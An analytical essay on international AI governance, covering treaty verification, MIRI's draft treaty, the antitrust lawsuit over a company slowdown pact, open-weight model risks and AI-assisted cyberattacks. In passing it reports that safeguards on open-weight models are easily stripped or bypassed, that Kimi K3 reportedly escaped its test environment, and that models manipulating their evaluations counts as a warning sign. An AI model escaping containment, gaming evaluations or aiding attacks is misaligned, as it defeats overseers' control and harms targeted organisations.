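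The proof came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

In the formula's terms, *p* was low, and *L* turned out to be low too. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States complained to Moscow in private but imposed no public penalties, because they wanted good relations with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. An AI treaty with excellent inspectors could fail the same way if its members gave priority to other business with the cheater.

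Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. Frontier AI developers could raise the same objections to inspections of their data centres.

Biological weapons are harder to monitor than large-scale AI training in that a small laboratory with ordinary equipment can be dangerous, while frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is strong evidence against relying on a state's signature alone, but weaker evidence against an AI treaty verified through the chip supply.

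### The case against safety treaties

Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer, of the American think tank R Street, think even a treaty with checks would be a mistake for the United States. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), published by the legal website Lawfare, they argue that countries cheat when their security or prosperity is under threat. They expect authoritarian governments to ignore any limits and use the time to catch up with America or overtake it.

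McBride and Thierer also doubt that anyone could monitor an AI treaty. Nuclear arms control had a clear goal and dealt with materials that were scarce, expensive or hard to move. Even within one country, people disagree about what it means for an AI model to be safe. To check compliance, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and private code, which McBride and Thierer think rivals would be very unlikely to grant. They point out that companies had refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to their models.

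Their strongest point is about access. Companies have since become more willing to admit outsiders, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists evaluators with "employee-like access" among the principles Amodei now proposes for legislation. But admitting American evaluators does not commit an American company to admitting Chinese ones. A treaty could reduce the problem by limiting inspections to how many chips a site has and how they are running, so that inspectors would not read the model's weights or code.

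McBride and Thierer are also right that training is getting cheaper, but this mainly helps countries reproduce older models. Frontier developers spend the savings on larger or better ones. A treaty on frontier development could therefore keep relying on control of chips for some time, but a treaty meant to stop anyone from gaining a particular ability would become weaker every year.

The claim that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" goes too far. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. The Soviet Union signed START, which had detailed technical rules and elaborate verification. Russia accepted on-site inspections under START and its successor, New START, but publicly suspended its participation in New START in 2023, accusing the United States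 of breaking the rules. The treaties did not bind Russia permanently, but they limited its arsenal for many years.

McBride and Thierer support dialogue but oppose formally binding limits on American AI. Their opposition makes sense if the United States would obey a treaty and China would not, but less sense if both sides could detect a violation early and respond, because the United States could then resume work with most of its lead intact.

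### Proposals that do not depend on trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts much of this pessimism about trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, as in a stag hunt. She thinks the two countries share the fear needed for such cooperation. They disagree about privacy, censorship and military power, but neither would benefit from losing control of an AI system that could copy itself or build its own successor.

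Wagman's pact would slow or pause certain kinds of development at agreed warning signs, before any model had the dangerous ability they warn of. It would not set a general speed limit. Her examples of warning signs include a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual growth in the use of computing power. She considers perfect verification impossible and aims instead to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that keeping the agreement is the better strategy (*G* < *p* × *L*).

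Acting on early signs raises *p* and also lowers *G*, because a cheater would be further from a decisive advantage when the restrictions took effect. But most of her warning signs are visible only from inside a laboratory. Chip records and electricity use may reveal growth in computing power, but a foreign government would have to rely mainly on a company's own figures for how much of its research is done by AI. Companies close to a limit would have a reason to change how they calculate those figures.

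Martin and Kelly (2026) also choose rules that outsiders can check. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be subject to limits that people can verify, report on and independently audit. A limit on the process is easier to check than a promise about the result. For example, auditors could establish whether a company reported a training run before starting it, but might argue for months over whether the finished model was "safe". But a company can follow every step and still build something dangerous.

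The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of developers' models, information security and management above a threshold of training computation. An international network of AI safety institutes would run the system and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Work that passed the audits could continue, so the treaty would restrict a careful developer less than a ban would and give it less reason to cheat. The weak point is the decision to pause, because the United States and China would each have to believe that the other's institute would stop a company from its own country.

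Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would reserve the most advanced work for one international laboratory. Countries would then have less reason to race, since none could win alone. But each country would have to share its most valuable research, and a secret national project would be even more tempting if everyone else had stopped.

MIRI's draft treaty is far stricter. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require developers to report runs above 10^22 before they start and to hand over the training code. A council of 15 countries would approve challenge inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but not the veto that protected the Soviet Union. MIRI published the text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),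 which describes many of the treaty's numbers as guesses that need further study.

Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from its members. MIRI argues that these countries' position would weaken as their existing chips wore out or became obsolete, and that members would offer them supervised computing power to encourage them to join. This approach depends on China and the United States both being members. A coalition without China would face a rival that already has many chips and is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain.

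To discourage cheating, the draft permits sanctions, sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware, including in countries that never signed. These penalties might deter a small state, but they are much less credible against a nuclear power, since an attack on a data centre could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters want to avoid. A government would also hesitate to sign a treaty that others could cite to justify bombing it. MIRI accepts these risks because it considers a single uncontrolled superintelligence worse than nuclear war. Readers who think extinction is unlikely will find the penalties disproportionate.

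### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American developers who made an agreement among themselves instead of waiting for a treaty would also face an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement.

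In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

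On 18 September four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of paying subscribers. They claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and a court order. In their complaint, which contains no leaked documents, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

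Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to private competitors deciding together to slow down. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they have no objection to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that safety is too important to leave to "private self-serving agreements".

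If the companies are in a stag hunt, each most needs to know that the others will hold back, and public statements are a natural way to find out. The lawsuit threatens this source of information, because if such statements count as evidence of an illegal agreement, cautious lawyers will advise silence and each company will have to guess what the others will do.

Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a training delay when he published his second essay on 30 November. One delay does not show that a company would hold back for long while its rivals advanced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei sets out voluntary steps and principles for legislation that would apply to every developer. Mowshowitz's list of these principles includes a speed limit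 to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

An antitrust exemption has little support in Washington. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress has not enacted it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an exemption.

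According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. The article describes an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Critics of big business share this suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

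The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

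This is more reassuring for shared tests and incident reports than for a slowdown. One of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and a company defending a joint delay would have to explain how its argument differed.

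A law that required every developer to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of each other. The complaint stresses that no agency has ordered the conduct. An international agreement, applied through national law, could therefore give American companies the legal protection they cannot safely arrange among themselves. The agreement would need support from an administration that currently opposes both the slowdown and the exemption.

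## Open-weight models: what an agreement can still reach

A law or treaty can make a company pause a model only while the company still controls it. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

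The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2, according to Lawfare. The licence lets any business download the model and run it on its own hardware. If someone had then found a dangerous weakness in GLM-5.2, no company or government could have switched it off.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, ban users, or repair safeguards when people find ways around them, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Some safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests, are part of the model itself, but people who have the weights can often remove them.

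*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes. A treaty that only banned harmful uses of published models would have the same weakness.

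### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the leading closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

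Other measurements do not show the gap closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from an American research group, put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October 2026. On its index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If cyber capabilities double every four months, as AISI has estimated, a model four to seven months ahead is about 2 to 3.4 times as capable on that measure. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers later found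 that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had overtaken GLM-5.2 but was also far behind the leading American models.

These comparisons mostly start from a closed model's public release, which often comes months after its developer began using it internally. An agreement could therefore give defenders more warning by requiring developers to report a dangerous ability as soon as they find it.

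Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Z.ai, which publishes GLM, signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, so it has already promised to set limits on severe risks. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also published open-weight models. All these companies are based in G20 countries, and the Manchester Compact could in principle cover them all.

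### Whom an agreement could bind

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The possible chokepoints range from a model's training to its use, and a rule has to reach more people at each later stage.

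During training, an agreement could bind the developer, the makers of its chips and any cloud company that rents it computing power. But a compute threshold designed for the largest closed models can miss open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimates that seven open-weight models released between July 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. All seven are below the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but above the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

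The same estimates weaken the claim that only a handful of organisations could ever train such models. A cluster of 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed could perform 5 × 10^24 operations in about ten weeks. Those chips would cost about $60 million at the price in MIRI's draft. Few organisations can do this today, because a developer also needs scarce staff and has to pay for failed experiments, but the number will grow as training gets cheaper.

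Control over chips also depends on American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power.

A company controls every copy of a model only until it publishes the weights. A government could require tests, an outside review or a waiting period before release, and an agreement could commit several governments to the same rule.

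The United States has mostly exempted open-weight models from export licensing. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 required an export licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not for open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. An article in Tech Policy Press says open-weight models are exempt because their distribution cannot be contained after publication. That is a good reason not to license every download, but it does not rule out requiring a licence before the weights are first published.

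MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models too. A compulsory licence could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

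China's position matters more, because its companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's July call to "encourage open source". In the same speech, Xi asked for AI to be secure and controllable, and Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Chinese rules on generative AI already cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

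After a model's weights are published, an agreement could still bind the websites that distribute them, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that run models for customers. MacCarthy argues that a ban could reach these businesses and push a dangerous model underground, where most companies and users would not look for it. He also quotes an opposing view from AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate users.

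Both claims can be true of different people. An ordinary company will not search criminal forums for a banned model, but a determined attacker needs only one working copy. The largest models are harder to use in secret because they need specialised hardware, which many people would have to rent. That obstacle is temporary, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

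MacCarthy thinks the real gap is offshore companies and data centres that American law can't reach, which is a reason to seek an agreement with China. Negotiators would have to define hosting carefully. The June order raised the question of whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from a foreigner. The Harvard Law Review has discussed this question, which remains unsettled.

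Anyone who has a model's weights can modify it. Lawfare reports that two days after the American order against Anthropic, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A rule could require public bodies and companies to test a modified model before publishing it. Testing would catch some accidental damage to safeguards, but the rule would do little about people who modify models anonymously.

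An agreement can do least once someone is running a model in private. Model weights can also cross a border without passing through customs, unlike nuclear material. In August 2025 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a project to map how malicious actors could obtain AI and to assess whether existing arms control frameworks could help (*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025). *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which the institute published in November 2026, examines the growing risks as open-source AI spreads among malicious non-state actors, and why policy has not kept pace.

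### What one missing developer costs

Suppose five developers, A to E, would each publish a model with the same dangerous ability, in months 6, 8, 9, 12 and 15. If an agreement stops the developers it binds from publishing, the ability becomes available when the first unbound developer publishes.

| Developers bound | First to publish | Month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 6 | None |
| A and B | C | 9 | 3 months |
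| A, B, C and D | E | 15 | 9 months |
| A, C, D and E | B | 8 | 2 months |
| B, C, D and E | A | 6 | None |

Three of these agreements bind four of the five developers, but the delay ranges from zero to nine months, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to an agreement's effect. If the missing developer were equally likely to be any of the five, the average delay would be four months. Once A and B have signed, adding C extends the delay by three months, but adding D or E without C doesn't extend it at all.

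Binding all five would prevent publication only until a sixth developer caught up. The agreement would also have to survive the temptation to leave.

The dates may also depend on the agreement. C, which is not bound by it, might learn from models that others publish, so keeping A's model closed could slow C down. But C might also speed up if it saw a chance to be first.

The release of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss illustrates the problem of incomplete coverage. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount that OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 for more safety tests. The company trained a version to do harmful tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. If OpenAI had withheld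 gpt-oss, the public would still have had similar models soon afterwards.

OpenAI's standard has another weakness, because it compares a new model with those already available. If C publishes a dangerous model in month 9, A and B could argue that their own models add little extra danger. One developer outside the agreement would then free the others from their restrictions. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this, but A and B would have to keep their models closed while the public used C's.

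The June order is a less clear example. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. GLM-5.2 was available the next day, but CAISI assessed it as significantly weaker than the strongest American models. Z.ai must have trained it before the order, so the restriction cannot have led to its development, though it may have helped the model find customers.

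### How well built-in safeguards hold

A late or incomplete agreement would matter less if safeguards still worked after a model's weights were published, but current open-weight models give little reason to rely on them. In its July tests, AISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro barely hindered testers. V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but the testers easily overcame the refusals. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped British and American testers develop attacks on software without refusing.

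Even a model with stronger safeguards may lose them within days of release. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of advanced models.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist removal, or to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* calls both methods promising but early-stage. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to a test can make an apparently durable safeguard fail, so test results can be misleading. If a treaty accepted a developer's own test as proof of durability, developers could comply easily, and the treaty might not protect anyone.

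Removing dangerous material before training looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge much better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and the models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones.

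Filtering is probably less suited to preventing hacking. Biological weapons are a narrow subject, whereas finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. Removing those skills would make a model much less useful.

MacCarthy argues that safety rules for open-weight models are still worthwhile. He points out that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by training another model on their answers. The comparison is only partly fair, since the developer of a closed model can look for this behaviour and cut off the customer. His stronger argument is that open-weight models can cause accidents in ordinary use, even when the user means no harm. Cybersecurity researchers say, for example, that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment. Tests before release could find such faults, and most users would have no reason to undo the repairs.

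### What defenders can do with a delay

In the example with five developers, suppose a closed model first had the dangerous ability in month 1. Without an agreement, defenders would have five months before developer A published, which is within AISI's estimate of the current gap. An agreement that bound A and B would give defenders eight months, and one that bound everyone except E would give them 14.

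For software flaws, three extra months could let defenders use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. But defenders would also have to deliver repairs to users faster. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. The researchers did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An agreement that delayed the next model would not protect users from attacks that current models can produce.

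Some defences, such as vaccines, may take years to develop and test, so delaying publication by three or even nine months might make little difference to the harm from an engineered virus. For such dangers, preventing publication is much more valuable than postponing it.

If an agreement delayed each new generation of open-weight models by three months, defenders would have three extra months to prepare for each one. The delays would not add up to a longer lead, however long the agreement lasted. The extra time helps only if governments and companies know what to fix and have the money to fix it, so a warning system could matter as much as the delay.

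### The case for openness

An agreement that restricts publishing model weights would sacrifice some of the benefits of open models. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and AISI says some of its safety research requires this access. A hospital or law firm can run a model without sending confidential data to the developer. It can also adapt the model and be sure that nobody will change or withdraw it later.

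Open-weight models are cheaper too. AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per run with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which performed worse. Low prices help small companies compete, but they also help attackers.

Openness can also help defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) supports a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Instead of export controls, it proposes focusing on the firms that provide access to models, which it considers often best placed to act. An agreement that binds hosting services would fit this approach, although a person who runs the model at home does not need those services.

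The June shutdown strengthened the case for openness outside the United States. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were down worldwide for 18 days, which encouraged Chinese developers and showed that the American government in effect had a "kill switch". Foreign businesses that depend on the models have good reason to fear such a switch, though safety officials may want one.

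Poorer countries also have an interest in open-weight models because they can use them without paying for their development. A Lawfare article quotes a description from Malaysia of Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", and compares the models to subsidised telecoms equipment, which brought customers into a wider Chinese system. The weights may be free, but a country still needs chips, data centres and engineers to use them, and it may become dependent on whoever supplies those.

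Özcan and colleagues found few studies of how much advanced open-weight models contribute to economic growth, so they cite estimates for open science and open-source software instead. They also report that GitHub, a platform for sharing code, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. GitHub also had more contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America, which it attributed indirectly to open AI tools.

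To keep most of these benefits, Özcan and colleagues propose matching a model's openness to its risk. Developers could still publish most models freely. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold, approved researchers could download its weights, as they can obtain sensitive medical data today, while others could use the model in a controlled environment without seeing the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

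Limiting downloads to vetted researchers has failed before. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. One dishonest or careless researcher can make restricted weights public. Controlled environments are safer because the weights stay with the host, but the host can then cut users off.

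Identity checks make a model less open even when they work. An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers, "destroying the core of open access". This is a strong objection to checks on every model, including small and harmless ones, but a weaker one to a rule that covers only the few models that could help someone cause a disaster.

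A country that gave up access to those models would probably want something in return, such as cheap use of a hosted version. After the American order in June, it might also want a guarantee that no single government could switch that version off.

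## Criminals and terrorists: how rules for states reach them

Treaties rarely depend on the consent of the people they restrain, including criminals and terrorists, because international law usually reaches individuals through their governments. In the Hague Convention of 1970, for example, states promised to punish aircraft hijacking severely, and to either extradite hijackers found on their territory or refer the case to their own prosecutors.

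After a state accepts an international duty, its parliament makes the prohibited conduct a crime and may require licences for dangerous goods. Regulators apply the licensing rules to suppliers, who have premises, bank accounts and something to lose. If the attacker is abroad, the police ask a foreign force to share evidence or make an arrest. An AI agreement could work the same way, for instance by obliging states to make AI companies check certain customers.

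### Resolution 1540

The broadest example is UN Security Council Resolution 1540. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network of suppliers. Existing weapons treaties dealt mainly with states' own actions. On 28 April the Security Council unanimously adopted the resolution, which orders every state not to help non-state actors in any way to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against making or acquiring such weapons, and control the materials through secure storage, border checks and export licences.

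The Council used its power under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to bind all members, so no country had to ratify the resolution. President George W. Bush had proposed it only seven months earlier. Some governments objected that 15 states were making law for all the others.

A committee of the Council collects reports on national laws and helps match states that need assistance with those offering it. It cannot inspect a laboratory or fine a government. Nearly all states have sent at least one report, but a country can pass a good export law and still have no customs officers trained to recognise the goods it covers.

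The resolution does not mention AI, but a terrorist who uses AI to design a biological weapon would break the laws it requires states to pass. States must also control related technology on their national lists. A government could therefore add an AI tool for designing viruses to its list without a new resolution, though nothing requires it to. The resolution does not cover hacking or fraud.

### The cybercrime conventions

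The main treaty on those crimes is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which governments signed in Budapest in 2001. About 80 countries have joined. They must outlaw hacking, damaging data and computer fraud. Their police must be able to order companies to preserve data quickly, because records of an attack may disappear within days. Each country must also keep a contact point open around the clock for foreign requests.

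China and Russia never joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Russia promoted a United Nations convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and which takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. Both countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Human rights groups and technology companies objected that governments could use it to request electronic evidence about any crime punishable by four or more years in prison. In some countries, that includes criticising the government. If more countries joined, investigators could ask more of them for help, but would also receive more requests that they ought to refuse.

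Rules that rely on states to stop criminals and terrorists work badly where the state is weak. A government with few investigators may accept every duty and still be unable to find a gang on its territory.

Safe havens are a different problem, because the government could act but does not. In March 2025 Israel extradited Rostislav Panev, an alleged developer for the ransomware gang LockBit, to the United States. American prosecutors had also charged the gang's alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, but he is Russian, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Under the treaties, a state that refuses to extradite its own citizen is supposed to consider prosecuting at home, but this helps only if its prosecutors are willing to bring a case.

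Requests for police cooperation do not help when the government that receives them sponsors the attackers. The FBI, for example, blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. In such cases, the remaining options are sanctions, diplomacy and better defences.

### Misuse in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks it had seen since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which an AI model plans an attack, runs the hacking tools, reads the results and chooses the next step. Developers originally built these frameworks to help organisations test their own security.

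*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks. The agency found that attackers worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply, but exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future frameworks may be stealthier. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. A national law that made organisations fix known flaws might do more against this sort of attack than an agreement about AI.

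Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's later finding does not contradict this, since attacks can increase more slowly than the number of known flaws.

The best evidence of AI's contribution comes from individual attacks in which investigators identified the software. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes several that involved ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX while trying to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting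 an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another China-based group, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them.

People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks in these campaigns. The same was true of an earlier operation against about 30 targets, in which Anthropic found that its model Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work on its own, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

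There is much less evidence about the total. On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the bureau named no culprits and announced no arrests. The bureau also didn't give the number of incidents. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

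Japanese data show a rise in unauthorised access but do not isolate the effect of AI. Companies told Japan's privacy regulator of 830 cases in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate was about five times as high. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but gives no figure.

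Another explanation it offers is that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers, each of which may then file a report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) also points to this explanation. The often-quoted total of 260 million affected people, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once, while the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies. They show a severe rise in reported breaches, but AI's contribution to it is only suspected.

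Fraud statistics have a similar gap. The FBI attributed $8.6 billion of losses to investment scams and confirmed AI's involvement in $632 million of that, about 7%. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* infers that most victims did not recognise AI's role. Some surely did not, but many of the scammers may not have used AI.

### Lewis's case against an agreement on biological weapons

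After American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, wrote for the center that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons were premature. He argues that leaders must first see the same threat and agree that they need to deal with it. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow such an understanding, but he sees nothing like it for AI. He also thinks every extra participant makes agreement harder and that China might enter talks mainly to slow the United States.

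Lewis thinks the practical difficulties are just as serious. Brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons, so inspectors cannot easily tell a legitimate plant from a dangerous one. Missile controls can specify a range and a payload, but nobody understands AI well enough to write limits that would last. He would rather amend existing agreements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

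His political argument is weaker for terrorism than for the race between states, because neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from an epidemic started by terrorists. UDLAP Observatorio Global, summarising a study by Chan, O'Hanlon and colleagues on misuse by non-state actors, calls cooperation among the major AI powers feasible. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, has published a similar argument for American and Chinese cooperation on biological risks from open-source AI.

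Leaders have also shown more interest than Lewis suggests. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with AI helping to verify it. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) took the offer seriously. Trump and Xi have since agreed on a channel for AI safety. Neither the speech nor the channel is a commitment on biological weapons.

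Small groups do negotiate more easily, as Lewis says, but terrorists can work from countries outside the group. The 15 governments on the UN Security Council solved this problem in Resolution 1540 by writing a rule for every country. The United States, China and Russia could each veto a similar resolution on AI.

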